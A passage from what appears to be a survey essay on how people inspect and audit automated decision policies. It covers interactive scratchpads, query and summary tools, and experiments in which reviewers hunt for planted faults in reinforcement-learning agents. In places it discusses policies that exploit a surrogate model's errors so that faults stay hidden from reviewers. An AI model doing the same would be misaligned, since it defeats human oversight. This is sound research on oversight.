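Rule 6 prescribes insulin and has seven conditions. The last one is

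0.03 × Hispanic ≤ 0.76 × emergency admission

| Hispanic | Emergency | Comparison | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 ≤ 0.76 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 ≤ 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 ≤ 0.76 | Yes |

Only Hispanic patients need an emergency admission to meet this condition, but the translation requires one for every patient and does not mention ethnicity. Rule 6 applies only to patients without a musculoskeletal diagnosis, and the translation reverses this condition too. It also includes patients in their thirties, whom the printed rule excludes. It correctly excludes Asian patients and those sent by a court.

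Shahrzad and colleagues use rule 6 to illustrate how readable rules expose possible bias. They point out the condition on Asian patients, call it medically valid, and note that one could delete such a condition if it were unjustified. They do not discuss the condition on Hispanic patients, which a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find. Their argument is partly right, since no method that simple would work on a neural network. But a reader of the English version would have no reason to do the arithmetic.

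Even a careful reader can't tell which drug the policy would recommend. For example, rules 2, 3, 5 and 6 all apply to a 65-year-old white patient who is admitted as an emergency with an injury and has diabetes as the second diagnosis and heart disease as the third. Each of these rules recommends a different treatment. For this task, EVOTER chooses among the applicable rules by comparing numerical weights attached to their actions, but the published rules omit the weights. In the expert's version, only rules 3 and 4 apply to this patient.

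The mismatch could come from misprints in the rules rather than from the translation. Rule 1 requires a tumour diagnosis to be greater than 33, but that feature can only be 0 or 1. If 33 is a misprint for 0.33, the rule requires a tumour diagnosis, while the translation excludes patients who have one. The tables above would also change if the program rescaled the features before applying the rules.

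A program could find such discrepancies if someone first wrote the English version as exact conditions. It would apply both versions of the rules to the hospital records and list every patient who matches different rules in the two versions. Under the 0-or-1 assumption, rule 5 alone would put every patient on that list.

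## Letting decision makers question the policy

Someone who reads a rule set has to work out what it will do in a given case. With interactive inspection they can ask, and software calculates the answer. What they can learn depends on what the tool lets them change or ask about:

- the action (the tool is then called a scratchpad): what would happen if we did this instead?
- the situation: what would the policy recommend in another place or on another date?
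- the balance between objectives: what would it recommend if cost mattered more?
- the policy's behaviour: when does it do this, and why?

### Changing the action

In the public land-use demo by Young and colleagues, the user picks a cell on a map and an evolved policy. Their published example uses a cell in the United Kingdom and a policy from the middle of the Pareto front. Two charts show the current and recommended land use. The recommendation has less pasture and cropland and more rangeland and secondary forest. It changes 28.96% of the land and lowers predicted carbon emissions by 26.02 tonnes per hectare. The user can then switch to a policy that changes less land, or move a slider for each land use and see new figures for carbon and land changed.

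Decision makers can check a proposal with simple arithmetic before they move any sliders. The carbon figure is an average over the whole cell, so dividing it by the share of land that changes (26.02/0.2896) gives about 90 tonnes for each hectare changed. A forester can compare that with what local woodland stores. A cell at this latitude covers roughly 450 square kilometres, so the policy would change about 130 of them, and an official would probably ask who owns that land. The model also assumes that the whole change happens at once.

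The sliders also limit what decision makers can ask. They cannot ask about replacing wheat with orchards, because the data combine all crops into one category, or spread the change over five years.

The chart of current land use can also reveal errors in the input data. Where local data are scarce, the underlying dataset spreads national statistics evenly across the country, so a local official may notice that the chart shows the wrong land use for their area. A recommendation based on that starting point is doubtful even if the policy is good.

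### Changing the balance

The pandemic tool by Miikkulainen and colleagues lets the user choose a country on a map and move a slider through 20 policies, which range from fewest cases to fewest restrictions. In their example session, for Italy on 18 May 2020, the strictest policy imposes every restriction at full strength, and predicted cases fall. Lifting all restrictions, at the other end of the slider, makes predicted cases rise steeply. A policy in between lifts most restrictions but keeps schools and workplaces closed, and predicted cases fall almost as fast as under the strictest policy. If the user then tries one that also opens workplaces, predicted cases may start to climb. After trying these four policies, the user has a good idea of which restrictions matter most according to the surrogate.

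The original tool had no scratchpad, but the developers later added one. Miikkulainen and colleagues had proposed it because officials have information that the system lacks, for example that their country can't enforce a certain restriction. Cognizant AI Labs' *Pandemic Resilience Use Case* (2021), a set of slides, shows that users can start from the policy's recommendation, the current measures, the strictest possible measures or none at all. In the example, the user relaxes the restrictions on schools, work, home and transport and tightens those on masks, testing and international travel. The aim is to get the same result with different measures, but according to the slide the attempt does not quite succeed.

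Miikkulainen and colleagues also hoped that users could convince themselves that no better plan was likely to exist. A few manual trials can hardly justify that belief, because there are about 10^620 possible schedules for the next 90 days, according to evolution.ml's *AI-based Intervention Recommendations for COVID-19*.

### Asking why

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) lets players question a learned policy in a clone of the video game Super Mario Bros. If the character keeps running into an enemy and dying, the player can pause the game, go back to the moment before the collision, select "Why didn't" and choose the action "jump right". About five seconds later, the tool compares jumping right with the policy's action, including how dangerous each is and which goal it serves over the next two seconds. A "Why did" question compares the policy's action with its second-best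 option. The player can also propose a better action and goal, and the tool then takes 5 to 30 seconds to retrain the policy for similar situations.

Thirteen people without expertise in reinforcement learning tried the tool, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that they could diagnose and repair the policy. The tool turns probabilities into words and describes any chance of up to 10% as "impossible", which would be unsafe in a field such as medicine. A doctor could read that a fatal reaction was impossible when it happened to one patient in twelve.

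### Asking when

Users can ask a "why" question only after they have noticed something odd. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool for finding such moments in recorded runs. In one version, a policy drives a green car along a simulated four-lane highway. A program labels every frame of many prerecorded runs with simple facts such as "lane 1" or "behind another car". The user fills in menus to describe how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between.

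In the example session, the user first asks for clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 4. After watching some of them, the user wonders how the policy behaves in traffic and adds the condition that the car must stay behind another car throughout. The tool then finds clips that fit the new description.

Behind the menus, the software turns each query into a formula in temporal logic, the type of language that people struggled with in the capture-the-flag experiments. The second query becomes

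(lane 1 and behind) and X(behind U lane 4)

where X means "from the next frame" and U means "until". The user never has to read this. The software converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the labels one frame at a time. Suppose six frames show the car in lanes 2, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, always behind another car. The software reads forward until a matching clip can end, which is at frame 6. It then reads backward until it has a complete match, which starts at frame 3, and plays frames 3 to 6.

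Amitai and colleagues chose menus after pilot studies in which people typed requests freely. Many requests were too vague to search for, such as one for clips where a frog "takes time before jumping on a log". The highway menus allow 30,000 queries, but only about features that someone chose to label.

If a user searches the recorded runs for a behaviour and finds no match, the policy may never behave that way, or the runs may not include a situation in which it would. If 300 independent runs contain no match, the behaviour probably occurs in less than 1% of runs (the rule of three).

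The same idea would be easy to apply to land use, because each recommendation there is a single decision. A user could filter a table for the cells where the policy removes more than half of the crops.

### Summaries that somebody else chose

A fixed summary spares the user from thinking of questions. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir presented in 2018, selects moments from a policy's runs by their importance:

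importance(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the policy's estimate of its future reward, so this is essentially the weight that VIPER gives to a state. It is high where a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward. The software shows the most important moments, with a few frames before and after each.

Amitai and colleagues object that the designer picks the criterion for a summary and the user has no control over it. In their study, people looking for problems in a policy did better with queries than with a fixed summary. Still, a summary can show a danger the user would never have thought to ask about. The main weakness of a summary is that it relies on the policy's own estimates. If the policy wrongly rates all actions in a dangerous state as equally good, the state's calculated importance is close to zero and the summary leaves it out. It therefore makes sense to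 offer both queries and a summary.

*AutoDOViz* (Weidele, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface from IBM Research that summarizes a policy's behaviour as rules. It is designed for data scientists who train policies for business problems. The user selects some of the policy's recorded runs, and a program learns rules that predict the action from the state. The first rule covers the largest group of cases, and each later rule covers cases that the earlier ones left unexplained. A chart shows how many cases each rule covers.

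The rules depend on which runs the user extracts them from. Early training runs may not represent the finished policy, and using too few runs makes the rules less accurate. To check the rules, a user could extract them twice from different late runs. If the two sets differ a lot, neither reliably describes the policy.

Thirteen data scientists tested AutoDOViz on a bakery's stock problem and other examples, and completed 93.1% of the tasks correctly. But the tasks about the policy's behaviour used diagrams of its movements between groups of states, and none tested whether people understood the rules. Nine of the thirteen trusted automated decision optimization both before and after the session, while the other four moved from distrust to neutral. One participant could not see what happened inside the system but still said "it does seem to inspire trust", which is a bad sign for a tool meant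 to help people check a policy.

### Why a scratchpad can confirm a mistake

A scratchpad has a more basic limit than its range of sliders:

1. The search kept the policy because the surrogate predicted good outcomes for its actions.
2. The scratchpad uses the same surrogate to predict the outcomes of the user's alternatives.
3. If the surrogate overrates some kind of action, the recommendation will look good again, and better alternatives may look worse.
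4. The user can then spot the error only by knowing something that the surrogate does not take into account.
5. If the user and the surrogate share the error, it stays hidden however many alternatives the user tries.

In the pandemic tool, the network that scored candidate policies during the search also draws the curve of predicted cases, as evolution.ml describes. Because of a constraint built into the 2020 version, a user who tried stricter and stricter measures would have seen predicted cases fall or stay level every time. The user might have mistaken this built-in assumption for a finding.

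Users can still catch some of the search's mistakes with the scratchpad, such as an absurd recommendation for an unusual cell that had little effect on the average score. If the surrogate predicts that the recommendation will turn out badly, a user who happens to open that cell can find a better action by moving a slider.

To see which other errors a user could catch, take a farming district with 40% crops, 30% pasture and 10% secondary forest. The policy recommends turning 15 percentage points of crops and 10 points of pasture into forest. Suppose the surrogate predicts that every converted hectare absorbs 90 tonnes of carbon. This is right for the cropland, but the pasture lies on deep peat, and draining and planting it would release 60 tonnes per hectare. The user tries leaving the pasture alone:

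| Plan | Land changed | Predicted carbon (tonnes per hectare) | Actual carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's recommendation | 25% | −22.5 | −7.5 |
| User's version, pasture unchanged | 15% | −13.5 | −13.5 |

The user's version is 6 tonnes better, but the scratchpad shows it as 9 tonnes worse. A user who trusts the scratchpad will put the pasture back into the plan.

The same user could catch several other problems:

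- *A missing objective.* The demo doesn't predict harvests, but the chart shows crops falling from 40% to 25% of the land, so the district would lose three-eighths of its cropland.
- *An infeasible action.* If the law protects the pasture as common grazing land, a local official will know that the plan can't go ahead.
- *An implausible response.* If converting one more percentage point of pasture lowered the prediction by 10 tonnes, each converted hectare would have to absorb 1,000 tonnes. A forester would see at once that this is wrong.

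The peat case is different because the prediction of 90 tonnes looks reasonable. A soil scientist would object to it, but someone who believes planting trees always absorbs carbon would not.

### What experts add

The officials, doctors and farmers who use these tools know things that no dataset contains, so the argument above probably applies mainly to users who know too little. This knowledge is the best reason to build a scratchpad. It also makes a claim such as "experts reviewed the policy" hard to judge without knowing which experts, since a panel of economists might approve the plan for the peat without knowing much about peat.

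Experts can also share the surrogate's mistakes because they learned from the same cases. In the earlier hospital example, a doctor who remembers how patients on the drug fared, but not how ill they were before treatment, could easily make the surrogate's mistake of concluding that the drug is harmful, and the scratchpad would then seem to confirm that conclusion.

Even experts who know better may not act on what they know. An easy precaution, based on the flat-price experiments, would be to have users write down roughly how much carbon each change should save before the scratchpad displays any number. A large gap between the user's estimate and the displayed number would then lead to a discussion, instead of the user immediately changing their view.

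### A second opinion inside the tool

The tool can also show evidence that did not guide the search. One option is a second model. The land-use team already has several, and for a British cell there is an obvious candidate. A network trained only on Western Europe had an average error of 0.025 tonnes per hectare there, compared with 0.046 for the global network that guided the search. (Outside its region it is poor, with an error of 0.334 worldwide.)

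Users could also compare the network's predictions with those of the team's linear model. The linear model considers only the change in land use, so it gives the same prediction for the same change in Scotland and the Sahara. If the network predicts a much larger benefit, the difference must come from the location, the starting land use or a nonlinear effect, and the user can ask an expert about these.

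However, all these models learned from the BLUE simulation, so they will probably agree even where BLUE is wrong. For the pandemic, Miikkulainen and colleagues suggested adding standard epidemiological models, which calculate how infections pass between groups of people. These rest on different assumptions, so their agreement with the surrogate would be stronger evidence that the surrogate is right.

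The tool could also show the past cases most similar to the one in question. For the British cell, it could list the ten records with the most similar starting land use, location and type of change. If none of those cells had changed by more than 3% in a year, the user would see, without understanding any statistics, that the prediction for a 29% change is an extrapolation. But the outcomes in these records also come from BLUE, so they can't be used to check whether BLUE is right.

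Users of the pandemic tool can go back to an earlier date and compare its predictions with what happened. For Italy on 16 March 2020, the model predicted far fewer cases under a full lockdown than occurred. Miikkulainen and colleagues suggest that people were not yet following the rules closely, and that the population may have been older and more susceptible than elsewhere. The model was trained on data from 20 countries at a later stage of the pandemic, when people may have been more careful. This comparison gives users good reason to doubt the tool's predictions for a lockdown in a country where few people have noticed the danger yet.

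Practitioners seem to want this kind of evidence. Weidele and colleagues interviewed six specialists in decision optimization, five of whom had more than 20 years of experience. Some asked for tools to test a solution on historical data, try it in different scenarios and replay its decisions.

Similar cases don't help with every error. If hospital records leave out how sick patients were, the ten patients whose records are most similar may have been much healthier or much sicker than the current patient.

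### Use by governments

The best-known claims of real-world use come from the COVID-19 pandemic. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Computer Models Select the Best Public Health Interventions for COVID-19* reports that work by Miikkulainen and colleagues led to the Pandemic Response Challenge. XPRIZE, an organization that runs prize competitions, held the challenge from November 2020 to March 2021. Teams first predicted case numbers and then recommended restrictions, and the field narrowed from 100 teams to 50 finalists.

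One of the two winners, a team from Valencia in Spain, had unusually close links to its regional government. MIT Media Lab's *Alum Nuria Oliver co-leads XPRIZE winning team* describes Oliver, who coordinated the team, as a commissioner of the Valencian presidency, and dates the collaboration to March 2020. The team also included a government representative, according to Cognizant AI Labs. Its work for the government included models for individual health districts that estimated quantities relevant to policy decisions (Open Internet Governance Institute, *Data Science for Social Good*, 2022). For the competition, the team built its own interactive display, which offered up to ten plans with the predicted cases and strictness of each.

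*Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19*, the team's own summary, presents this collaboration as real-world validation of the models. Young and colleagues write that results from the competition informed decision makers during Valencia's 2021 surge. They don't say which official used a tool, what that person asked, or whether any restriction changed as a result. The team's close ties to the government make it plausible that the models reached people with power. But because some people both built and used the models, the government's interest is weaker evidence of their quality than an outside user's would be.

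There is less evidence on the reopening of Iceland's schools. Young and colleagues mention it only in passing, and Cognizant AI Labs' slides list recommendations for Icelandic schools in August 2021 among the project's highlights. Iceland also had a finalist team of a data scientist and two mathematics students. According to the University of Iceland, all three had worked on the country's own COVID-19 prediction model, and their task in the final round was to propose ways to reopen society safely. So Iceland had people who could have put such recommendations to use, but neither Young and colleagues nor the slides describe what the schools would have done without them.

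The slides also mention 1.2 billion views of the competition's results, but views measure publicity rather than use. Judging whether a scratchpad helps officials catch errors would require a log of the recommendations they saw, the changes they made and their reasons. The log would be easy to keep, because the software already processes every change.

### What regulators ask for

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, so it does not need review by the Food and Drug Administration. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A scratchpad alone would probably meet this condition poorly. It shows a doctor what the surrogate predicts for another dose, but not which patients the prediction is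 based on or why it differs from the doctor's own judgement. Showing the doctor similar past patients would come closer to meeting the condition.

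## Experiments in which people look for faults in a policy

A log of how officials use a scratchpad would record which recommendations they changed, but not which bad ones they overlooked. Researchers need to know where the faults are to measure what people miss, so they put a fault into a policy and ask people to find it. Most of these experiments use an agent, meaning a policy that acts step by step in a game or simulation.

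### What a meaningful experiment needs

An experiment needs to give some reviewers a sound policy, because the share of faults found is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms. It also needs a control group that reviews the policy without the aid, because the fault may be obvious even without help.

Psychologists use a measure called d′ (d-prime) for how well people tell faulty cases from sound ones:

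d′ = z(share of faulty policies flagged) − z(share of sound policies flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Reviewers who flag 80% of faulty policies and 20% of sound ones have a d′ of 1.7. Reviewers who flag 95% of faulty policies and 70% of sound ones catch more of the faulty policies, but their d′ is lower, at 1.1.

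Counting false alarms is harder when people review single decisions, because they may report real faults that nobody planted. In the experiment in *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), participants reported decisions by an agent that they considered abnormal, and a peer review settled whether each one was. The researchers then calculated the share of abnormal decisions that participants found and the share of reports that were wrong. They also changed the reported decisions and measured whether the agent did better. This extra test is useful because a report was probably a false alarm if changing the decision made the agent do worse.

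The task given to participants also matters. Noticing that a policy is faulty, working out when the fault occurs and choosing the better of two policies are different tasks. In many experiments, the researchers tell participants that there is a fault, so the participants do not have to notice it themselves, which may be the hardest part of a real review.

### Telling a faulty policy from a sound one

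In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tested whether people with no expertise in machine learning could pick out a faulty agent in the video game Space Invaders. The player's ship moves along the bottom of the screen, shoots at approaching aliens and takes cover behind barriers. The researchers trained one agent normally and another with the ship hidden from its view. The second agent needed 160 million game steps of training to play well enough that the fault was hard to see.

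Sixty people played the game for five minutes and watched each agent win one game. They then said which agent had a malfunction, or that they couldn't tell. They also said which object it was blind to: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

Next, participants studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent. Each explanation paired a moment in the game with a changed image in which the agent would supposedly act differently, and highlighted the differences. For half the participants, a neural network generated the changed image. The other half saw the most similar real image from 25 million recorded ones. After each explanation, participants ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. At the end, they saw a tally of their ticks and answered the original questions again.

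With the generated images, the number of people who picked the faulty agent rose from 17 to 27 of 30. Nobody had named the exact fault before, and 18 did afterwards. With the real images, the number who picked the faulty agent fell from 19 to 14 of 30, and only five named the fault. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Since both groups got a second try at the same questions, practice alone can't explain the improvement with the generated images.

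The starting figures show that watching a policy succeed can mislead people. Someone who guessed both answers would be right one time in eight, so if all 60 people had been guessing, the chance that none of them named the fault would be about 1 in 3,000. The videos apparently led people away from the right answer, perhaps because an agent that steers its ship through a whole game appears to see the ship.

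The generated images revealed the fault because the faulty agent's ship stayed in the same place in all of them. The real images often differed from the original in many ways at once, and in some the ship had moved, which hid the fault. But the generated images were poor explanations, because when other researchers fed them back to the two agents, the agents took the intended action only 17% to 18% of the time. The images were good at showing which object an agent ignores, but they might be of little help with other kinds of fault.

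Participants also knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty. Someone reviewing a single policy has no sound policy to compare it with and doesn't know whether it has a fault.

### Doctors and unsafe doses

Members of the AI Clinician's team have run experiments closer to a real review. In 2025, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues reported a study in a simulated intensive care unit, with a mannequin as the patient. Doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for sepsis, saw a safe or unsafe recommendation from an AI system, and could then change their doses. They rejected about nine in ten of the unsafe recommendations and three in ten of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of nearly 2.

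A doctor may reject a safe recommendation because they prefer another safe dose, so not every such rejection is a false alarm. Still, if only 5% of recommendations were unsafe, about one in seven rejections would be of an unsafe dose.

The explanations that came with the recommendations probably didn't alert the doctors. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but spent no more attention on the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe. They had also written down their own dose before seeing the system's, so they could recognise an extreme recommendation by comparing the two. The experiments on flat prices suggest the same precaution of recording one's own answer first.

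An earlier experiment by the same group, published in 2023, separated the effect of an explanation from that of the recommendation. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors prescribed doses for patient cases on a computer. In some cases they had no help, and in others they saw what colleagues had prescribed, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with an explanation of which patient features had mattered most. The recommendations strongly influenced the doctors' doses, and adding the explanation did not noticeably change that influence. The experiment did not measure whether doctors detected faults, but if the explanations had helped them decide when to follow the system, the doses would probably have differed somewhat.

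### Working out what sets off a fault

People who know that a policy misbehaves also need to know when, so that they can repair it or avoid the situations where it fails. Amitai and colleagues tested whether people could work this out with ASQ-IT, the tool that finds clips of a simulated car that match a user's description. They combined two driving policies into one. The first drove normally until the car was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen. The second then took over and tried to crash into other cars.

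Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to find what triggered a fault in a policy. Eight used ASQ-IT, while five watched clips that the HIGHLIGHTS method had selected for their importance. All first saw two clips of the fault and proposed possible triggers, then tested these ideas with their tool.

Four of the eight ASQ-IT users ended up identifying the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched fixed clips. With so few people, this difference is far too small to rely on. If the tools were equally good, a gap at least this large in favour of ASQ-IT would occur about 31% of the time.

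How people reached their answers is more informative. After the first two clips, four of the five people in the HIGHLIGHTS group had the exact trigger among their ideas, compared with two of the eight in the ASQ-IT group. Three of the five later gave up the correct answer for a vaguer one. They complained that they couldn't call up the clips they needed to rule ideas out. ASQ-IT users could search for cases where the car was in the second lane but not above another car, or above another car but in a different lane. Six of them revised their ideas, and four of those six improved their score, including one who had started with a completely wrong theory about speed.

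One of the researchers sat with each participant and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have made them more careful than they would have been alone. Amitai and colleagues reported the main results in the first version of the study in January 2023, so the longer version adds detail rather than a second experiment.

A larger trial, reported in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer benefit. Seventy people recruited online watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee and had to work out what had changed in its kitchen. The researchers had trained each robot in a kitchen that never changed, then removed, moved or blocked an object. The recipes used strange ingredients, such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense.

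Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. The 37 people in the treatment group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of what the robot would have needed to see to act correctly. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| Change in the kitchen | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
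|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The two groups took about the same time. The pictures made the task similar to a game of spot the difference. This is a fair way to help people, but it may not work for faults with no visible cause.

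In the hardest case, which deserves the most attention, the robot fails because a non-essential object is missing. It has learned to depend on something irrelevant, much like a network that prescribes a drug because of the ward a patient is in. Even with the pictures, 73% of participants did not find this cause.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, found no benefit from a more elaborate explanation. Their method starts with a crash by a simulated car and uses an evolutionary search to find small changes to the car's earlier actions that would have prevented it. One group of participants saw these changes. The control group saw only which earlier action had to change, not what the car should have done instead. After ten examples, both groups judged nine new crashes without seeing explanations.

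The two groups, each with 30 participants, correctly identified the action to change in 42.6% and 42.2% of cases (115 and 114 of 270 answers). They found a correction that worked in 17.0% and 18.5% of cases. The experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 8 percentage points in the first result by chance, or somewhat more because each person gave nine answers, but a large benefit of one kind of explanation over the other is unlikely. Both groups had some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none.

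Repairing a fault is harder still, and there is less evidence about it. In the Super Mario experiment by Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, all but one user fixed the bug that stopped the character from finishing the level, and users also fixed several bugs that the researchers hadn't asked about. But the experiment had no control group, so some users might have managed with a simpler tool.

### Why ratings don't answer the question

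Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than testing whether it helps them, but the results often differ. Gajcin and Dusparic's participants rated the alternative actions significantly more useful, detailed and actionable than the simpler explanations, and were more confident that they understood the car. However, they were no better at diagnosing crashes. A safety review that relied on these ratings would still have chosen the alternative actions.

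An experiment with three Pac-Man agents had nearly the reverse result. One agent hunted ghosts when they turned blue, one went for power pills, and one mainly stayed alive. Among the 81 participants, those who saw the best generated images identified the strategies of 1.65 agents on average, compared with 0.8 for those who saw none, but they weren't more satisfied. People who saw images from Olson's older method were significantly less satisfied than those who saw none, although they scored somewhat higher on average.

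Better understanding didn't lead to better decisions either. When participants had to choose which agent would score more points or survive longer, none of the groups did significantly better than the others. The cautious agent survived about nine times as long as the ghost hunter but scored less than half as many points. Someone who knows that an agent avoids ghosts can't infer that it will score less unless they also know how the game awards points.

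In the coffee experiment, satisfaction and trust rose along with performance, but the people who reported more trust had just watched four failures. Trust is useful only if it is higher for sound policies than for faulty ones, and this experiment had no sound policy for comparison. Ratings were also a poor guide in the 2023 experiment, where how useful doctors said an explanation was did not correlate with whether it influenced their doses.

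Looking for faults can distort trust. In another experiment, with 234 people, researchers had participants debug an AI system, hoping they would learn when to rely on it. Instead, the participants relied on it less overall, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early on. If a review has this effect, people may reject sound recommendations along with faulty ones.

### After-Action Review for AI

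The experiments described so far changed the information reviewers see, but it is also possible to change how they use it. In an after-action review, soldiers discuss what was supposed to happen in a mission, what happened and why. Researchers at Oregon State University and their colleagues adapted this method for people assessing an agent and called it After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI). The reviewer stops at set points, answers the same questions each time and records any faults.

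Without a fixed procedure, people assess agents in whatever way occurs to them. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) point out in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* that two reviewers may then reach very different conclusions about the same agent only because they assessed it differently. This is a problem for any organisation that has to approve policies, since the result would depend on who did the review.

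Early evidence for the procedure was mainly descriptive. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, interviewed and observed people using it and found both strengths and weaknesses. In two later studies by Dodge and colleagues, participants said that it helped them organise their thoughts, and they considered the agent from a wide range of perspectives. Some participants saw explanations based on the agent's own model of the game, including its predictions of what would happen next, and showed that some of these predictions were wrong.

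That last result is relevant to policies evolved on a surrogate. A reviewer can compare a prediction with events or with their own knowledge, but will find little to disagree with in a statement that "the pasture was important" to a decision.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) then compared participants who used the procedure with a control group who did not. Participants knew the type of game well. Those who used AAR/AI found significantly more faults, and were on average almost six times as likely to find any particular one. They were also more precise, so they didn't find more simply by reporting everything that looked odd. According to AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022), DARPA, the American defence research agency, was impressed enough by the results to extend the project's funding by a year.

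Participants also named the faults they found. Khanna and colleagues suspect that this encouraged them to think about types of fault instead of single incidents, which may be part of why they did better. The idea is easy to try on other policies. For example, a land-use reviewer who labels one strange recommendation "removes all pasture near towns" can then use software to search the other 24,203 cells for the same fault.

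### What goes with success

The table sets out the experiments that report how many people, or what share of answers, were right.

| Study | People | What they looked for | Right with the aid | Right in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues, generated images | 30 | The agent that can't see its ship | 90% | 57% (same people, before) |
| Olson and colleagues, real images | 30 | The agent that can't see its ship | 47% | 63% (same people, before) |
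| Amitai and colleagues | 13 | What makes a car start crashing | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 (fixed clips) |
| Singh and colleagues | 70 | What changed in a robot's kitchen | 65% | 27% (no pictures) |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | 60 | The action that led to a crash | 42.6% | 42.2% (simpler explanation) |

The rows can be compared by whether the aid made a difference within each study, but not by their percentages, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the chance of a lucky guess.

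The two clearest gains in the table came from aids that made a hidden fault visible. In one case a ship never moved, and in the other an object was missing from the kitchen. Both times, participants were still judging the agent that the explanations described. Gajcin and Dusparic set a harder task. Their participants had to generalize from ten crashes to new ones without help, and a crash depends on several earlier moves. An official who supervises a policy from memory faces a task more like this one.

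Expertise matters less than one might expect in these games. People with no background in machine learning did very well with Olson's generated images, while half the graduate students using ASQ-IT missed the exact trigger. In the capture-the-flag experiments, familiarity with formal methods helped only a little. Expertise does matter when people need specialist knowledge to recognise that an action is wrong. A doctor can recognise a dangerous dose without understanding the policy, but most people could not, however good the explanation.

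Freedom to ask questions probably helps people test their ideas, as the ASQ-IT sessions suggest, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is weak. Participants in the Space Invaders and coffee experiments improved a lot without it. AAR/AI, by contrast, restricts reviewers to a fixed set of questions. In both AAR/AI and ASQ-IT, people state what they expect and then look for evidence against it. That this explains the results of both is still a guess, because no experiment has isolated its effect.

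Most of the samples are too small to settle such questions. If an aid raised the share of people who find a fault from 50% to 70%, a useful improvement, an experiment in which each person judges one policy would need about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Every group in the table has fewer than half that many. Asking each person about several policies makes better use of a small sample, though nine answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of nine people.

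### Planted faults and the faults that search produces

Even a large experiment is useful only if the planted faults resemble real ones. The car that switches to a crashing policy resembles a policy that fails in a situation nobody examined, because it drives well until a rare combination of conditions occurs. The coffee robot's failures come from distribution shift. But none of these agents had a causal error or an omitted objective.

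A more basic difference is that anyone can see that driving into another car is a mistake, whereas the actions of a policy that exploits a surrogate's mistakes look right. A reviewer who knows little about soil could watch such a policy recommend planting trees on deep peat a hundred times and see no reason to object.

Some studies avoid the problem by using faults that arose naturally during training. In the ACTER experiment, for example, the trained car crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), three developers and two designers of a game-playing agent examined games that it had lost. The explanations showed the future moves and results that the agent had considered. In one explanation, the agent predicted that a base's health would increase, which the rules of the game make impossible.

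The fault probably arose because the agent usually won late in its training, so it rarely practised with badly damaged bases and learned little about them. Policy search can produce the same kind of fault, since good candidates seldom end up in bad situations. However, the five people who found the fault had built the system, and they looked only at lost games, where they had reason to expect mistakes.

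*Beyond Value* (2022) reports a related study with people who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but knew neither the agent nor the game. They wrote rules that the agent's predictions should obey, and software searched for violations. The agent violated one participant's rule that if a base's health in the top lane is zero, the chance of winning in that lane should be zero. Some rules rested on participants' misunderstandings of the game, so violations of those were false alarms. Altogether, participants wrote 110 rules that the researchers judged sound or at least worth investigating.

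This approach suits surrogates well. An agronomist can write "draining peat should never absorb carbon" without understanding neural networks, and a program can test the rule on millions of cells. Someone still has to think of the rule, but only once, and not while looking at a recommendation that seems reasonable.

With natural faults, nobody knows how many the reviewers missed. Software engineers have an old method for estimating this, called error seeding, which uses planted faults as a yardstick. If reviewers find 8 of 10 planted faults and 12 natural ones, the estimated number of natural faults is

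12 × 10/8 = 15

so about three remain. The calculation assumes that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers find only 40% of natural faults instead of 80%, there are 30, and 18 remain. For policies evolved on a surrogate, the planted faults in these experiments are probably much easier to find than the natural ones, so the method would make a policy look safer than it is.

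In a more realistic experiment, researchers could build a simulated world whose true outcomes they know, train a surrogate on records that omit something, such as soil type, and let a search evolve a policy that exploits the surrogate's errors. Half of the reviewers would get this policy, and the other half would get one evolved on a correct surrogate. Within each half, some reviewers would have a scratchpad that uses the same surrogate as the search, while others would also see a second model or similar past cases. Counting the faults found and the false alarms in each group would show whether a scratchpad helps people notice the surrogate's mistakes or reassures them.

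## Errors that checks have found in real systems

Checks have found some of the errors that arise in training without anyone planting them. Most published accounts come from the people who built the system or the check, who know the details best but also choose which cases to publish.

### Asthma and pneumonia

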